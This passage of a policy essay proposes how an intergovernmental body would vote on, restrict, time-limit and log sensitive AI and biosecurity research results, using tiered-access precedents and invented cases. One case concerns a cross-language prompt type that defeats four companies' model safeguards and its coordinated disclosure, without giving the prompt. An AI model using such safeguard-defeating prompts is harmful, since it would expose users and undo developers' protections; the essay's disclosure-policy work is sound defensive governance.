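| 7 of 10 | 0.001% | 99% | 1% | 65% |
| All 10 | Almost 0% | 35% | Almost 0% | 3% |

In the hard case, requiring a seventh vote cuts harmful releases from 5% to 1% but also blocks about a third of harmless results. The panel of nine should therefore use a simple majority of five for most decisions. It should require six votes to release a result that could help someone kill many people, because a mistaken release would be much worse than a mistaken restriction.

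These figures assume that members make their mistakes independently. In practice, a single bird flu manuscript may have misled the whole American board. If a misleading briefing convinces every member that a harmful result is safe one time in 20, the panel will release 5% of such results even if it requires a unanimous vote. The panel should ask a second expert, with no connection to the authors, to describe the result. Members should also write down their own judgement before they hear anyone else's.

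### Who has the final word

The panel's vote should be final unless someone appeals, but this works only if the losing side complies. Bostrom and colleagues point out that an international group cannot rely on national law for this, because the country that most favours release will probably allow it. Members should therefore agree when they join not to release a restricted result while the restriction lasts, and a government that refuses should have no vote.

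Each member would still need control over the secrets it supplied, such as intelligence or a company's confidential data, because otherwise it would supply none. This control amounts to a veto, which should cover only the supplied material. The public log should record every use of the veto.

One serious objection to making people defer to a group is that many advances began with people who defied their contemporaries, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. They reply that people may remember successful dissenters better than failed ones, and that a vote could include outsiders. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, observes that people often cite the curse when they want to stop somebody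 else from acting. An embarrassed government could do the same. The rules should therefore protect a researcher who reveals that the body is hiding misconduct, provided they do not publish a working attack.

### Deadlines and appeals

Thirty days is a realistic limit for a panel's review. Biohub, which offers AI models for biology, says its reviews of requests for restricted material may take up to 30 days (*Request for Research Access*). The 90 days that US biology reviewers normally get would be too long, because a weakness in an AI model can spread to millions of users in less time. In an emergency, three panel members should be able to restrict a result and warn those affected within three days. The full panel would then confirm or overturn the decision.

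For most results, a missed deadline should count as permission to publish, which gives the panel a reason to decide on time. If the panel misses the deadline for a result that could help someone kill many people, the result should go straight to the appeal panel, since it should not be released because of an administrative failure.

Researchers could appeal against a restriction, and a member government could appeal against a release within seven days if it gave written reasons. Five people who had not taken part in the first decision would settle the appeal by majority within 14 days. A government could therefore delay a release by up to three weeks but could not block it alone. Each side should choose one of the experts speaking at the hearing. Otherwise the body could be accused of choosing speakers who favoured one outcome, as NIH was over the bird flu papers.

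### Access and expiry dates

Once the panel has restricted a result, somebody has to decide who may see it. The American government failed to arrange this in time for the bird flu papers. Microsoft researchers did arrange it for a paper on a weakness in biosecurity screening, which *Science* published in 2025 (Wittmann et al.). They placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, and delayed publication until organisations had widely adopted a fix.

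Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) describes a system in which applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The material is in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Successful applicants sign an agreement suited to what they receive, including a promise not to pass it on. IBBIS may release material once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the programme running indefinitely.

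This arrangement solves several problems that defeated the 2012 plan, including who decides and who pays. As far as the researchers know, it was also the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard. But it covers only one paper, and Microsoft Research gives no figures on how many people have applied or how many IBBIS has refused. An intergovernmental body would have many more results to manage, and some applicants would work for rival governments.

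Carter and Butchello (2026) also propose tiers of access in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. NTI, the non-profit that published the framework, stresses that developers should apply the same transparent criteria to everyone, so that responsible users can show they qualify. An intergovernmental body should publish its criteria for the same reason, and should tell unsuccessful applicants which criteria they failed to meet.

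Restrictions should expire unless a majority renews them. NIH took ten years to reopen most of the pooled genetic data it had closed within days. A limit of 90 days would suit a weakness that developers can repair, and a year might suit a technique that would help a competitor. Material about weapons could stay restricted for two years at a time. If the body does not vote in time on weapons material, the material should stay restricted, but the body should have to announce that it missed the deadline.

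### A public log of decisions

National institutes publish little about how they decide what to withhold. Canada's guidance leaves the decision to each evaluator. *Our Research Agenda*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, says the institute cannot publish all its methods and goals because its work is sensitive, and gives no details of the work on dual-use science. The institute tells developers about weak safeguards. Among governments, it focuses on sharing findings with the rest of the British government, the United States and national security partners, while also working with the Network.

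There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run tests related to national security, because testers need very sensitive knowledge. But The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute keeps much of its research private, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it would be dangerous to publish.

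A log would at least let them see the pattern of decisions. An entry might read: "4 March. Weakness in safeguards. Four developers informed. Working method restricted, 7 votes to 2. Expires 2 June." It would not name the models or describe the attack. A similar register already exists in medicine. IDHea's *Transparent policies and procedures* promises a public list of researchers given access to its health data, with each project's title and approval date. Entries appear 90 to 180 days after approval and the start of the project.

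An intergovernmental body may also need to delay some entries, since news of an unrepaired weakness could prompt attackers to look for it. It should still publish the total number of restrictions every three months. If 40% of results about one country's models were restricted and 5% of those about another's, journalists and parliaments would know to ask about the difference.

### Three invented results

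**A statistical method.** A team develops a way to estimate how often a model succeeds at a task from fewer attempts. The team answers no to every question on the form, so the project starts without a panel review. When the paper is ready, a staff member notices that its worked example uses logs from a hacking test. The researchers replace them with simulated numbers, which show the method equally well, and publish within the week. The review log records only that staff cleared the paper.

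**Test questions about weapons.** An institute wants to write 400 questions, with expert-checked answers, to test whether models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Based on the form, the proposal goes to the panel, which approves it on condition that the team works on computers with no internet connection. The panel also decides in advance what will be public, to avoid an argument once the questions are written.

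When the set is finished, the institute publishes its method for writing the questions, the scores of several models and a few harmless examples. It keeps the questions and answers on its own computers. Other members can send staff to the institute to test a model, but they receive no copy. One government asks for a copy to improve its defences, and the panel refuses because that government can get the scores it needs without one. Because outside researchers cannot judge the quality of the questions, two experts from another country read 50 chosen at random and publish their opinion. After two years the panel would probably renew the restriction, unless the same answers had become easy to find elsewhere.

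A researcher is comparing how models refuse requests in different languages, a project that staff cleared as harmless. She finds a type of prompt that defeats the safeguards of models from four companies and reports it the same day. Three panel members restrict the method. The body tests each model, sends each company its own results, and warns governments about the kind of harm without describing the prompt.

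The full panel confirms the restriction for 90 days. Three of the companies run their models only on their own servers and repair them in that time. A retest with prompts the body had held back shows that one repair is superficial, so the panel gives that company another 30 days. The fourth company cannot repair the copies of its model that people have already downloaded. When the extension ends, the panel publishes the general finding and a list of the affected versions. It withholds the working prompts for another 90 days while users of the downloaded model switch to a newer version.

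This is the hardest case because no publication date suits everyone. Publishing the prompts would endanger people who still use the old copies, but withholding them would stop other developers from checking their own models with them. The body can partly make up for withholding them by testing any developer's model on request.

### Objections to the procedure

The review will delay some useful work. If staff spend a week on each of 200 projects a year, and the panel spends another 30 days on ten of them, the average delay is eight or nine days. That is short compared with what most journals take, but the estimate assumes the body has enough staff to meet its deadlines. The Partnership on AI warned that slow or arbitrary reviews could make researchers resent the whole idea of considering risks.

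Powerful members could also capture the process. Limits on each country's seats prevent the United States or any other government from outvoting the rest, but a government can still threaten to withdraw its money or access to its companies' unreleased models. A long-term fund like the one Microsoft gave IBBIS would help with the first threat. The second has no good answer while a few American companies develop most of the leading models, although a public log would at least reveal a sudden run of decisions in one government's favour.

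Officials may call a result dangerous when it is only embarrassing. The body can ask panel members whether they would restrict the same result if it concerned a different company or government, but they could answer dishonestly. An outside inspector should therefore read a random sample of restricted results each year and report how many of the restrictions were justified. The inspector would need full access and a fixed term that no government could cut short.

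Restricted results may leak, and every reviewer adds to the risk. Most panel members can decide after reading a description and watching a demonstration, so only two or three need to examine a working attack, in a secure room and without taking copies. The body should also prepare a public warning in advance. If a method leaks, continuing to withhold it would mostly hurt defenders, so the body should immediately give them the details.

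The last objection is that AI models may rediscover a result within months, as Anthropic and OpenAI showed when they separately found weaknesses in cryptography. If the chance that someone else finds a result is 10% each month, the chance that nobody has found it is 73% after three months, 53% after six and 28% after a year. A restriction therefore often works for a few months but usually fails if it has to last a year.

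The panel should restrict results about a repairable weakness only if it can name who will repair the weakness and by when. The argument for longer restrictions is stronger for knowledge about weapons, where no repair exists and even a year's delay may be valuable. But the staff should regularly test whether models that anyone can download already produce the restricted material, running copies on their own computers so that the questions do not leak. If the models do, the panel should reconsider the restriction, because it may be keeping the material mainly from people who would use it for defence.
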